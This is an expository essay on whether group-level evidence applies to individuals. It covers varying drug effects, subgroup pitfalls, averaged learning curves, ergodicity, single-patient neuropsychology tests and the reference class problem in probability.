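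Psychiatrists commonly believe that patients differ widely in how they respond to these drugs, so the results were surprising. Winkelbeiner and colleagues concluded that it is reasonable to assume the average effect applies to the individual patient, although they could not rule out that some subsets of patients respond differently. Munkholm and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about antidepressants. But the two antidepressant analyses don't independently confirm each other, because both drew their trials from the same collection of 522 trials.

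Taken literally, the antipsychotic result implies that the drug's effect varies between patients, because a drug with exactly the same effect on everyone would give a ratio of 1, and the interval from 0.95 to 0.99 excludes 1. A narrower spread in the treated group is as much a sign of varying effects as a wider one, since a drug can bring patients' scores closer together only by moving some more than others. But very little variation is needed to produce a 3% difference in spread, and different dropout rates in the two groups could produce it too. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* (2026) treats a difference in spread only as a screening test, which may justify a closer look but can't prove that individual effects vary.

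### Why equal spread doesn't prove equal effects

The bigger weakness is that the ratio can be 1 even when a drug's effect varies widely between patients. In the blood pressure example, the spread was the same with and without the drug, no matter how much its effect varied.

A patient's improvement on a drug is the improvement they would have had on the placebo plus the drug's individual effect. The rule for the variance of a sum then gives:

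SD(drug)² = SD(placebo)² + SD(effect)² + 2r × SD(placebo) × SD(effect)

Here r is the correlation between a patient's improvement on the placebo and the drug's effect on that patient. If r is zero or positive, any variation in effects widens the spread. If r is negative, the last term is negative and can cancel the one before it. When the two groups have equal spread, SD(effect) is either 0 or −2r × SD(placebo). For example, if the standard deviation is 10 points in both groups and r is −0.3, individual effects could have a standard deviation of 6 points.

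We have good reason to expect r to be negative, because a patient who would recover almost completely on a placebo has hardly any symptoms left for a drug to remove, while a patient who would stay very ill has much more room to improve. The patients who look like the best responders might then be the ones the drug helped least, as Munkholm and colleagues illustrate with simulated data.

McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, used three methods to estimate r and got −0.62, −0.39 and −0.32. They applied the most cautious estimate, −0.32, to 66 antipsychotic trials with 17,202 patients and calculated that individual effects have a standard deviation of 13.5 points on a standard symptom scale, around an average benefit of 8.6 points. If effects follow a bell curve, a quarter of patients gain at least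 17.7 points from the drug and another quarter do at least half a point worse than they would on a placebo.

This reversed an earlier conclusion without any new evidence about spread. *Understanding variability* (Howes and Chapman, 2024) recounts that McCutcheon and others had already analysed the same 17,202 patients and found less variability on the drugs than on placebo. The new result comes from a shaky estimate of r.

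The method that gave −0.62 used patients who took a placebo first and an antipsychotic afterwards. It measured the placebo response as the change up to the end of the placebo period, and the drug's effect as the change after that. If a patient happened to have a bad day when the placebo period ended, the placebo response would look too small and the drug's effect too large. Such errors create a negative correlation even if the drug affects everyone equally. The patients had also just stopped taking antipsychotics, so what looked like a response to placebo was partly withdrawal, as McCutcheon and colleagues acknowledge.

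The figure of −0.39 came from comparing whole trials and has a similar flaw. The drug's effect in a trial is the drug group's improvement minus the placebo group's, so a placebo group that improves more by luck makes the effect look smaller. The figure of −0.32 came from a model that predicted the drug's effect on each patient from age, sex and severity of illness, using data from a trial with only 88 patients on placebo.

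Volkmann and colleagues considered the same problem for antidepressants and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that a large variation in effects would fit the data only if r were strong, which they judged "rather unlikely". They took the standard deviation on placebo to be 7.7 points and counted 6.5 points as a large variation in effects. With those figures, the equation requires an r of about −0.42 for equal spread. That is not much stronger than two of the estimates for antipsychotics, so if those estimates are roughly right, "rather unlikely" is too confident. But nobody can measure r directly in these trials, so for now we can't tell from the analyses how much either kind of drug varies in its effects.

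Even researchers who write about this subject can mistake variation in outcomes for variation in a drug's effects. Howes and Chapman imagine two antidepressants that each beat placebo by two points on average. The standard deviation of outcomes is 4 points in the first drug's trial and 10 in the second's. They calculate that about 7% of patients on the first drug and 27% on the second gain at least eight points over placebo. To do this, they treat the spread of outcomes as the spread of the drug's effects. But outcomes could have a standard deviation of 10 even if the second drug gave every patient exactly two points over placebo, in which case no patient would gain eight.

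### Patients at high and low risk

Treatments that prevent something bad provide better evidence for variation. Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter. It lowers a 40% risk to 30%, a drop of 10 percentage points, but a 4% risk to 3%, a drop of only 1 point. A doctor would need to treat 10 of the higher-risk patients to prevent one heart attack, and 100 of the lower-risk patients.

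So whether the effect "varies" depends on the scale. The relative reduction is the same for both patients, but the absolute reduction is ten times larger for the high-risk patient. Patients deciding on a treatment should generally care about the absolute reduction, because they must weigh it against side effects and costs. If the drug also causes serious bleeding in 2% of the people who take it, and a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, the high-risk patient has a net benefit of 8 percentage points and the low-risk patient has a net harm of 1 point.

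Surgery on the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, is a real example of this. Fatty deposits can narrow these arteries and cause strokes. Surgeons can remove the deposits in an operation called carotid endarterectomy, but the operation sometimes causes a stroke or kills the patient. By the late 1990s, trials had shown that surgery helped on average when an artery was narrowed by 70–99% and had recently caused symptoms. Yet only about 20% of such patients would have a stroke within three years on medical treatment alone, so most of those who had surgery took on its risks without needing it to prevent a stroke in that period.

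In 1999 Peter Rothwell and Charles Warlow tried to identify the patients who needed the operation. They built two models using data from patients in the European Carotid Surgery Trial whose arteries were narrowed by less than 70%. One model predicted the risk of a major stroke without surgery, and the other predicted the risk of a major stroke or death from the operation. They combined the models into a score based on seven traits and tested it on 990 patients with severe narrowing, whose data they hadn't used to build it.

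Surgery lowered the five-year risk of a major stroke or surgical death by 33 percentage points among the 162 patients with high scores. It made no detectable difference among the other 828 (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.54). The average reduction across all patients was about 5 points, which described neither group well. The interval for the lower-scoring patients is wide enough to include a useful benefit or a real harm, so the study doesn't prove that surgery was useless for all of them.

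Rothwell and Warlow said others needed to check the score on outside data. According to the University of Oxford, the model of stroke risk without surgery later performed very well in a North American trial called NASCET. When researchers pooled the carotid trials, they also found that surgery was much less effective after a delay. Surgeons had to operate on 5 patients to prevent one stroke if the patients joined a trial within two weeks of their last symptoms, and on 125 if they joined after more than twelve weeks. The pattern was consistent across the trials.

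Even the 33-point figure is an average, but the score replaces one average with two that differ enough to change the decision.

### Inherited differences

Genetic differences are another kind of evidence that patients respond differently, because a person's genes stay the same from one treatment to the next and doctors can test them beforehand. Codeine relieves pain mainly because the liver enzyme CYP2D6 turns some of it into morphine. People who inherit no working copy of the gene for this enzyme make very little morphine and get little relief, while people with extra copies can make so much that an ordinary dose poisons them. Researchers know why these patients differ and can measure the difference in morphine in their blood, so they don't have to infer it from who happened to feel better.

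The same enzyme matters in psychiatry. *Case report: application of pharmacogenetics in the personalized treatment of an elderly patient* lists it, along with CYP2C19, among the enzymes that break down most antidepressants and antipsychotics. Two patients on the same dose can therefore have very different amounts of drug in their blood. This is good evidence that they may need different doses, but weaker evidence that the drug will relieve depression in only one of them, since many other things affect recovery.

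Some cancer drugs attack cells with a particular genetic defect, such as the HER2 mutation in some breast cancers, and doctors test the tumour before prescribing them. Senn accepts that these drugs are a legitimate use of personalised medicine but notes that they reach few patients. By one estimate, less than 7% of US patients with advanced cancer benefit from drugs chosen this way.

### Subgroups and star signs

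If high-risk patients and patients with certain genes really do respond differently, it may seem sensible to search every trial for such groups. The usual way is to compare men with women, then old with young, then diabetics with everyone else, and so on. The best-known warning against this comes from ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988 that gave aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin clearly saved lives. The researchers then divided the patients by star sign:

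| | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 (11.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
| All other signs | 654 (9.0%) | 869 (12.1%) |
| Everyone | 804 (9.4%) | 1,016 (11.8%) |

Aspirin seemed slightly harmful to people born under Gemini or Libra, and the researchers published this to show how little such results mean.

We should expect a result like this even if aspirin works equally well for everyone. With about 150 deaths per star sign, each sign would have about a 7% chance of showing apparent harm or no benefit, and the chance that at least one of the twelve would do so is around 60%. Nobody believes that star signs affect how well aspirin works, but if the groups had been twelve age bands or twelve blood types, someone would have found a biological explanation for the exceptions.

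Subgroup searches can also miss real differences. Suppose a trial is just big enough to detect a drug's average effect, and half its patients are men and half are women. Compared with the overall estimate, the estimate for each sex has twice the variance, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. To detect a difference between men and women as large as the average effect, the researchers would need about four times as many patients.

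A 75-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to at least three subgroups, and the results for women, for diabetics and for people over 70 may conflict. Partly in response to this problem, a group of experts published the PATH statement (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity) in 2020. *Using Group Data for Individual Patients* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020) explains that the statement aims to estimate a patient's risk under each treatment from several relevant traits at once.

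*Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* divides the regression methods for studying how effects vary into three kinds: risk modelling, effect modelling and "optimal treatment regime" methods, which aim to sort patients into those who benefit from a treatment and those who don't. In risk modelling, researchers first predict each patient's risk of the bad outcome from traits such as age and severity of illness. They then divide the patients into groups by predicted risk, say quarters, and compare treatment with control in each group. This is one comparison along one scale, where a conventional search might run twenty. Researchers also have a reason to expect a pattern, because patients at higher risk have more to gain. Rothwell and Warlow did something close to this. In effect modelling, researchers also let the model estimate how each trait changes the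 treatment's effect. This can detect differences unrelated to risk, but it brings back the danger of the star signs, since the model may fit patterns that arose by chance. Methods that shrink weak patterns towards zero can reduce this danger.

*Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* applies risk modelling to a large stroke trial. Its risk model came from the trial's own data, although the PATH statement favours using a good model from elsewhere if one exists. A model fitted to the same patients may partly reflect which of them had bad outcomes by chance.

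*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (2025), a review of work since the PATH statement, reports that most trial publications still compare subgroups one trait at a time.

### Predictions that fail in the next trial

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested the hope that machine learning could find complicated patterns that doctors and simple models would miss. They used data from five trials of antipsychotics for schizophrenia. They had four-week results for 1,513 patients and 217 pieces of information about each, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and whether the patient got the drug or a placebo. Their models predicted whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks.

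The measure of success was "balanced accuracy", the average of the model's accuracy among patients in remission and its accuracy among patients not in remission. Guessing gives a score of 0.50.

| How they tested the models | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the same patients used to build the model | 0.72 |
| On patients held back from the same trial | 0.60 |
| On patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
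| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 |

When Chekroud and colleagues applied a model from one trial to another, it beat chance in only 3 of 20 attempts. The third row of the table matters most to doctors, because their patients were not in the trial that produced the model. Most published prediction studies rely on the kind of result in the second row.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the trials' patients may have differed too much, that the trials may have lacked the right data, or that outcomes may depend too much on local circumstances. The trials included teenagers, older adults and people in their first episode of illness, and remission rates ranged from 24% to 47%. But predictions were poor even between the most similar trials.

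The study is not quite evidence about whether patients respond differently to antipsychotics, although it is sometimes taken that way. A model that predicts remission may only be identifying patients who would have recovered on a placebo. The model's failure doesn't show whether the drugs' effects vary between patients, and success wouldn't have either. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to predict the difference between a patient's outcomes on two options, which is harder than predicting either outcome alone.

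*Efficacy of clozapine versus second-generation antipsychotics in people with treatment-resistant schizophrenia* (Schneider-Thoma, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) pooled individual patients' data from trials that compared clozapine, which guidelines recommend when other antipsychotics have failed, with newer antipsychotics. Patients with a shorter illness or more severe symptoms at the start improved more. But neither trait, nor the patient's sex, detectably changed how clozapine compared with the other drugs. The researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, so they may have missed a real difference. On current evidence, length of illness and initial severity can help a psychiatrist judge how much a patient is likely to improve, but they give no reason to choose one of the drugs over another.

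## Group patterns and individual processes in psychology

An average treatment effect can hide differences between patients, but it is still the mean of the effects on each of them. Psychologists often want to know how a process works inside a person, such as whether learning is gradual or sudden. An average across people can mislead them about this, because it can show a process that did not occur in any of those people.

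A group's average judgment can be accurate even when the individual judgments are not. In 1906, visitors to a livestock fair guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean of their guesses, 1,197 pounds, was almost exactly right. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) point out that individual guesses ranged from below 1,000 pounds to above 1,400, and that only one person gave the correct weight.

### Learning curves

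Suppose ten people are trying to discover a rule. Each scores 0% until they discover it and 100% from then on. One person discovers it on the first trial, another on the second, and so on up to the tenth. The average score rises steadily from 10% on the first trial to 100% on the tenth, just as it would if all ten people had improved by ten points per trial. On the fifth trial the average is 50%, but five people score 0% and the other five score 100%.

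A more realistic average learning curve can also fit both gradual and sudden learning. In the standard theory of gradual conditioning, on each trial an animal learns a fixed fraction of what it has left to learn. If the fraction is one-tenth, its learning after t trials is 1 − 0.9ᵗ of the maximum. Suppose instead that learning is all or nothing, and that an animal that hasn't yet learned has a 10% chance of doing so on each trial. The expected share of animals that have learned after t trials is also 1 − 0.9ᵗ. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two theories from the average curve, however many animals they train.

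The psychologist Murray Sidman warned in 1952 that a group's curve need not have the same form as its members' curves. William Estes took up the problem in 1956, and *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* summarises his warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. Estes still saw a use for averages, because a theory about individuals implies something about the group's curve. Group data can therefore contradict the theory, even though they can't show that it is the correct one.

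Averaging also preserves the shape of some learning curves. If everyone improves along a straight line, the average is a straight line too. Curves that level off usually change shape, as happened in *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both*, a study of surgical training. Participants practised tying knots with keyhole instruments 69 times. Most individual curves fitted a model with one phase of improvement, but the group curves fitted better with two, one fast and one slow. Mixing quick and slow learners would produce this pattern, because quick learners account for most of the early improvement and slow learners for most of the later improvement. But individual scores are noisier than averages, so some participants may have had a second phase too faint to detect.

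In 2004 Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined the records of individual animals from several kinds of conditioning experiment. They found that responding usually rose abruptly, and argued that the smooth learning curve in textbooks came from averaging across animals whose responding rose at different times. In their view, an animal starts to respond once it has enough evidence that food or a shock is coming.

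*The acquisition of conditioned responding* (Harris, 2011) tested this on 23 rats. Each rat got a food pellet after a 30-second sound or light, 20 times a day for 18 days, while a sensor counted how often it put its head into the food tray. Harris excluded one rat that almost stopped responding. For the other 22, responding took an average of 129 trials to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level, with a range of 7 to 357, so a few rats may have learned suddenly, but most did not.

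Harris also found that a method for detecting sudden jumps in learning can make gradual learning look sudden. Gallistel and his colleagues had published a method for finding the trial at which an animal's responding changes most sharply. When Harris aligned the rats' records at that trial, their average showed a sudden jump. But simulated rats that learned gradually, with random variation from trial to trial, showed a very similar jump, because the method tends to pick trials on which responding rose sharply by chance. Psychologists need individual records to settle how animals learn, but they also need a way to separate learning from noise, which averaging used to do.

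### Relations that reverse within a person

People who type fast tend to make fewer errors than people who type slowly. Yet a typist who speeds up makes more errors. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, credit this example to the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Some invented figures show how both statements can be true:

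| Typist | Errors per 100 words at usual speed | Errors per 100 words when hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 (at 30 words a minute) | 8 (at 40) |
| Experienced | 3 (at 60) | 5 (at 70) |
| Expert | 1 (at 90) | 3 (at 100) |

Faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But when any one typist speeds up by ten words a minute, they make two more errors, because hurrying leaves less time for care. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. An employer should look at the differences between typists when deciding whom to hire, but at how each typist's errors change with speed when deciding whether to tell the staff to hurry.

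People can also make the reverse mistake of inferring a group pattern from an individual process. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (2024) notes that someone who learns from an experiment that hurrying causes errors might wrongly expect fast typists to make more errors than slow ones.

People with mood disorders have higher average levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, but this doesn't show that a person's cortisol rises when their mood gets worse. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study that followed 30 people individually and found that the relation between mood and cortisol differed greatly from one person to the next.

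In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of more than 4,000 children aged 9 and 10 to look for patterns across children that reverse within individual children. The children had to press a button when they saw a "go" signal, but hold back if a "stop" signal followed. Children who were slower on average tended to have more activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in mind-wandering. But when a child responded more slowly than usual, activity in that network tended to fall.

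This is a striking result from a large sample, but the two analyses used slightly different measures of brain activity. Mistry and colleagues compared children using the difference in activity between successful stops and ordinary button presses, but studied each child using changes in the signal from trial to trial. This may explain some of the disagreement. Neuroscience News' *The Myth of the Average Brain* also overstates the finding when it says that a slow reaction "triggers" the fall in activity. A correlation within one child, like a correlation between children, can arise because a third factor, such as tiredness, affects both variables.

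### Ergodicity

Psychologists have borrowed the term "ergodic" from physics to describe a process in which following one person for a long time gives the same statistics as measuring many people once. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* credits the psychologist Peter Molenaar with bringing the idea into this debate.

Ergodicity requires that everyone follow the same pattern and that the pattern stay the same over time, and few human traits come close to meeting both conditions. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* gives the example of a population in which 20% of people smoke. If smoking were ergodic, everyone would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

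Fisher and colleagues tried to measure how far real data depart from this ideal. They used six existing datasets from the United States and the Netherlands, five tracking people's moods and one tracking their heartbeats. In one of the mood datasets, 43 people with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. These data form a grid with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. Correlating two feelings down a column shows how they relate within one person over time, while correlating them along a row shows how they relate across people on one occasion.

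They made nine comparisons, including these:

| Measures | Average correlation within a person (SD) | Average correlation between people (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
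| Positive and negative mood in depressed patients | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |

The average correlations roughly agreed in four of the nine comparisons and differed in the other five. None of the nine reversed on average as the typing example does, but individuals varied widely. The correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another. For some people in the study, avoidance and fear were unrelated, though therapists often assume they go together.

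The first three rows come from the dataset that mixed patients with healthy people. Patients tend to score higher on all of these symptoms, which probably raised the correlations between people.

Fisher and colleagues put most weight on the spread of the correlations, which was two to four times larger within individuals than in groups. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends partly on the size of the group. In the first row, the correlation has a spread of 0.23 from person to person, and the group's correlation has a spread of 0.07 from one occasion to another, with the same 78 people each time. A larger group would give a steadier correlation, and so a larger ratio, even if its members differed no more than before. The 0.23 is better evidence by itself. With about 130 ratings per person, chance would produce a spread of only about 0.07 if the ratings were independent,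 so most of the variation is probably real.

They also concluded that group findings apply to individuals "only" if a process is ergodic. In their 2019 reply, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried objected that this condition is too strict. Suppose people have different resting heart rates, but coffee raises everyone's by five beats a minute. Heart rate isn't ergodic, because a person with a resting rate of 55 never has the group's average of 70. But the average effect of coffee is still correct for each person.

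Adolf and Fried argue that researchers can often generalise once they have allowed for how people differ or change over time, and that randomisation is one way to do this. If an employer randomly chose half of the typists to hurry, that half would make more errors on average. The experiment would correctly show that hurrying increases errors, although a survey of the same typists would suggest the opposite.

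This is a good answer to the claim that group research can't reveal anything about individuals. But effects may still vary widely between individuals, as they may with drugs. Randomisation also would not have helped with the learning curves, because the psychologists wanted to know the shape of a process, not the size of an effect.

Psychology researchers seldom check whether a pattern found in a group also holds for the individuals in it. *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*, by Speelman, Parker and colleagues, examined a year of articles in three major journals and found that most researchers assume it does.

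### Why neuropsychologists study single patients

Neuropsychologists study people with brain damage to learn how the healthy mind works, and some of their most important evidence comes from single patients. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but could form almost no new lasting memories of events. Another patient, K.F., could reliably repeat only one or two digits but learned and remembered lists of words normally.

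H.M. and K.F. form what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which one patient fails at task A but not task B, and the other does the reverse. This suggests that the two tasks depend at least partly on different mental processes. Either patient alone would be weaker evidence. H.M. might have failed at long-term memory only because it is harder and any brain damage affects hard tasks first, but that would not explain K.F., who had trouble with short-term memory and not long-term memory. K.F.'s case was also hard to reconcile with the theory that information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory.

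Averaging the two patients' scores would hide this evidence. If one patient scores 20 and 100 on two tasks and the other scores 100 and 20, the average on each task is 60, which looks like a mild general impairment that neither patient has.

In 1986, Alfonso Caramazza made a general argument against averaging results across patients with brain damage. He argued that a patient's performance reflects a normal mind with a component missing or damaged, so researchers can safely average two patients only if both have damage to the same component. Researchers can't know this in advance, because the damage from an injury or stroke doesn't follow the boundaries between mental processes. They have to test each patient thoroughly to find out. If the patients differ, the average misdescribes both, and if they are alike, the researchers have already learned what they wanted from the individual results.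 Caramazza accepted averaging healthy people because he assumed that their minds have the same basic organisation.

Defenders of group studies objected that a patient's mind may have been organised unusually before the injury, in which case a theory built on that patient may be wrong about everyone else. Edgar Zurif, Howard Gardner and Hiram Brownell argued in 1989 that patients with a known syndrome, such as Broca's aphasia (halting speech with fairly good comprehension), have enough in common for researchers to study them together. Elizabeth Bates and her colleagues pointed out in 1991 that researchers who give many tests to many patients will find some dissociations by chance.

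Even a genuine double dissociation may not reveal two separate mental components. In 1995 David Plaut repeatedly damaged a simulated neural network that had learned to read words. Random damage to the same part of the network sometimes affected concrete words more and sometimes abstract words more.

Caramazza's argument is strong for his own question, which was what components a normal mind has. The worries about luck and unusual patients are reasons to look for the same dissociation in more patients, which doesn't require averaging them. His argument is much weaker for questions about a population, such as which injuries usually impair speech or whether a therapy helps. *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research* favours wider use of single-subject methods but acknowledges that some group designs provide important information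 about how general an effect is.

### Comparing one patient with a few controls

Even the study of a single patient needs a comparison group, because a score means little until we know how healthy people do. Researchers often have only a few suitable controls. Suppose ten healthy people average 50 on a memory test, with a standard deviation of 5, and a patient scores 35, three standard deviations below the mean. If healthy people's scores follow a normal curve with this mean and standard deviation, only about 0.1% of them would score that low.

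That figure is too confident, because it treats the average and spread of ten people as if they were exactly those of all healthy people. John Crawford and David Howell proposed a better test in 1998:

t = (patient's score − control mean) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

Here s is the controls' standard deviation and n is the number of controls. As *A taste for words and sounds* explains, the test is a version of the ordinary t-test in which the patient counts as a sample of one. The 1 under the square root allows for the variation of individual healthy people around the mean, and the 1/n allows for error in the estimated mean. Researchers use the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than the normal curve, because s is also an estimate.

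In the example, the denominator is 5 × √1.1, or 5.24, so t is −15/5.24, or −2.86. With 9 degrees of freedom, the one-tailed probability is about 0.9%, which is the estimated share of healthy people who would score as low as the patient. The patient still looks impaired, but such a low score is about seven times as common as estimated from the normal curve. With 100 controls and the same mean and spread, the share would be about 0.2%.

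The correction matters most for borderline scores. A researcher who uses the normal curve to flag the lowest 5% of healthy people will flag about 7.5% of them if there are ten controls and about 10% if there are five. The test makes small control groups usable, which is valuable for rare conditions. Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues recommend it for these conditions in *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* (2020), and apply it to Huntington's disease-like 2, a rare inherited brain disease.

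Running the test once on each task is not enough to show a dissociation. If the same ten controls had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 on both tasks, a patient who scored 40 on one and 41 on the other would get probabilities of 4.4% and 6.0%. With a 5% cut-off, this one-point difference would make the patient "impaired" on the first task and "normal" on the second. Crawford and Paul Garthwaite therefore developed tests that compare the difference between a patient's two scores with the differences between each control's two scores.

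In 2007 they published a Bayesian version of the single-score test. It gives practically the same estimate of the share of healthy people who would score lower than the patient, but adds a range around it. In the memory example, the estimate is 0.9% and the 95% range runs from almost zero to about 7%, so with ten controls it is still quite uncertain how unusual the patient is. *Neurophysiological Profiles in a Family with Multiple SHANK3-Related Phelan–McDermid Syndrome Cases* used both versions to compare each affected family member with ten controls.

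Neither version can correct for a badly chosen control group. A healthy 70-year-old may look impaired when compared with students. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a study of people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces, dealt with this by comparing participants both with controls of similar age and with all the controls. Each participant received the same classification in both comparisons.

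## Applying population figures to one patient

A control group shows how unusual a patient's test score is. Doctors also use groups to predict what will happen to a patient. If 25% of women similar to a patient have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, her doctor will usually tell her that her own risk is 25%. Philosophers call this direct inference, which means taking the frequency of something in a group as its probability for one member.

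Everyone belongs to many groups, which makes it hard to choose the figure that applies to one person. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, gives the example of Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man. In the example, 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, but 35.7% of those aged 32 do, so the probability that Roland smokes seems to depend on which group is used. His job, his home town and perhaps his father's smoking each put him in another group with another rate. Philosophers call the group that supplies the figure the reference class, and the difficulty of choosing it the reference class problem.

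### How narrow should the group be?

The usual advice is to use the narrowest group for which reliable figures exist. The philosopher Paul Thorn has defended this preference by measuring how accurate the resulting probabilities are. For example, half of a group of patients might be smokers, with 30% of the smokers and 10% of the non-smokers going on to have a heart attack. A doctor could give everyone the overall figure of 20%, or give each half its own figure. The error of a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a heart attack and 0 for none. The average error is 0.16 if everyone gets 20% and 0.15 if each half gets its own rate. Within any group, the single figure with the lowest average error is the group's true frequency, so splitting a group never increases the average error if the doctor knows the true frequency in each part.

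Doctors rarely know the risk among patients who closely resemble the one they are treating, because narrower groups contain fewer people. Suppose a registry has 10,000 patients, 20% of whom had a heart attack. Only 25 of the 10,000 match a new patient in age, sex, blood pressure and family history, and 8 of those 25 had a heart attack. That is 32%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 52%. If the doctor keeps matching on more facts, the group eventually contains only the new patient, whose outcome nobody knows yet. The Victorian logician John Venn accepted that many of these extra facts matter, and said that we ignore them for "a practical rather than a theoretical reason".

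So the advice depends on what counts as reliable. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed a precise rule for cases where the figures are ranges. The rule uses the tighter range if one lies inside the other, and otherwise uses the range for the narrower group. Wallmann shows that this can make the answer jump. Suppose the rate in the narrow group is between 20% and 60%. If the rate in the broad group is 20%, the rule gives 20%. If the broad rate drops to 19%, it no longer lies inside the narrow range, so the answer rises to a range of 20% to 60%.

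Kyburg and Teng's rule can also lead to bad bets. A company fills urns with balls, 51% of them red and the rest black. The share of red balls from its Taiwan division is somewhere between 1% and 52%. You win a prize if you guess the colour of a ball you draw from a Taiwan urn. The rule gives a 51% chance of red, so it favours guessing red. But nearly all of the Taiwan range is below 50%, so most people would sensibly guess black.

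Both problems arise because the rule uses one group's figure and discards the other's. Statisticians usually combine the two figures instead, giving the narrow group's figure more weight the more data that group has. For the patient with 25 close matches, this would give an estimated risk between 20% and 32%.

Sometimes a patient belongs to two groups, neither narrower than the other. Suppose 20% of diabetics and 30% of smokers develop a disease, and a patient is both, but nobody has studied diabetic smokers. Thorn (2019) discusses such cases in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. Kyburg and Teng would put the probability between 20% and 30%, but this can be badly wrong. If 10% of the whole population develops the disease, and diabetes and smoking are unrelated both among people who develop it and among people who don't, Bayes' rule gives 49%, because each factor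 raises the risk above 10%. A different assumption about how the factors combine would give a different figure, and the two known rates aren't enough to determine which assumption is right.

### Does a single patient have a probability?

On the frequency theory, a probability is how often something happens in a long series of similar cases, so the question "What is the probability that this patient will die?" has no answer. Richard von Mises, who developed the theory in the 1920s, said that the probability of death means nothing when it refers to a single person. A doctor who accepts this can tell a patient that 25 in 100 women like her will have a heart attack or stroke, but can't call that figure her own probability.

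Bayesians hold that a single event can have a probability, because they take probability to measure how strongly someone should believe something, given their evidence. Two doctors can give the same patient different probabilities of a heart attack without either making a mistake, if one knows that she smokes and the other doesn't. The view is also compatible with Claude Bernard's belief that every outcome has a cause. Even if the patient's arteries already determine whether she will have a heart attack, a doctor who can't see them may be right to put the probability at 25%.

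The Bayesian view is more useful at the bedside because a patient deciding whether to take a drug needs some figure to go on. But as Williamson (2022) points out in *Bayesianism from a philosophical perspective and its application to medicine*, the standard Bayesian rules do not require anyone to match their beliefs to known frequencies. Someone who knows that a die lands on 5 or 6 in two-thirds of throws could still start out believing that the chance of a 5 or 6 on the next throw is one-third. Most Bayesian philosophers therefore add a rule of direct inference, such as the rule of the narrowest group.

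Williamson argues that this addition makes the standard theory inconsistent. Suppose a die with some red faces and some black ones has landed red in two-thirds of a long series of throws. Direct inference gives the next throw a 2/3 probability of being red. You don't know which numbers are more likely, so you give a high score (a 5 or a 6) a probability of 1/3. You then learn that only the 5 and the 6 are red, so red and high must now be equally probable. The record of past throws is much better evidence than a guess about an unfamiliar die, so both probabilities should be 2/3.

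The standard theory gives a different answer. It requires conditioning, which means ruling out the possibilities that the new information excludes and keeping the others in their old proportions. Let *a* be the probability you originally gave to a throw that is both red and high:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Red | *a* | 2/3 − *a* |
| Black | 1/3 − *a* | *a* |

The four entries add up to 1, so the last must be *a*. Learning that red and high go together rules out red-and-low and black-and-high. The two remaining possibilities are equally probable, so the probability of red falls to 1/2, whatever *a* was.

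Williamson would keep direct inference but drop the requirement that every later belief come from conditioning one set of starting beliefs. He would have a person with new evidence work out their probabilities afresh, choosing the set that matches all the known frequencies and is otherwise as even as possible. The measure of evenness is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. For the coloured die, this gives 1/3 each to the 5 and the 6, and 1/12 to each of the other faces.

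A defender of the standard theory can reasonably reply that the calculation conditions only on red and high going together on the next throw, whereas you have learned which faces are red, which is more informative. You could have started out believing that this die lands red two-thirds of the time wherever its red faces are. Conditioning on the colours of the faces then leaves the probability of red at 2/3 and raises the probability of high to 2/3, with no contradiction. If a bystander had told you only that this throw came up either red and high or black and low, 1/2 would be a sensible answer.

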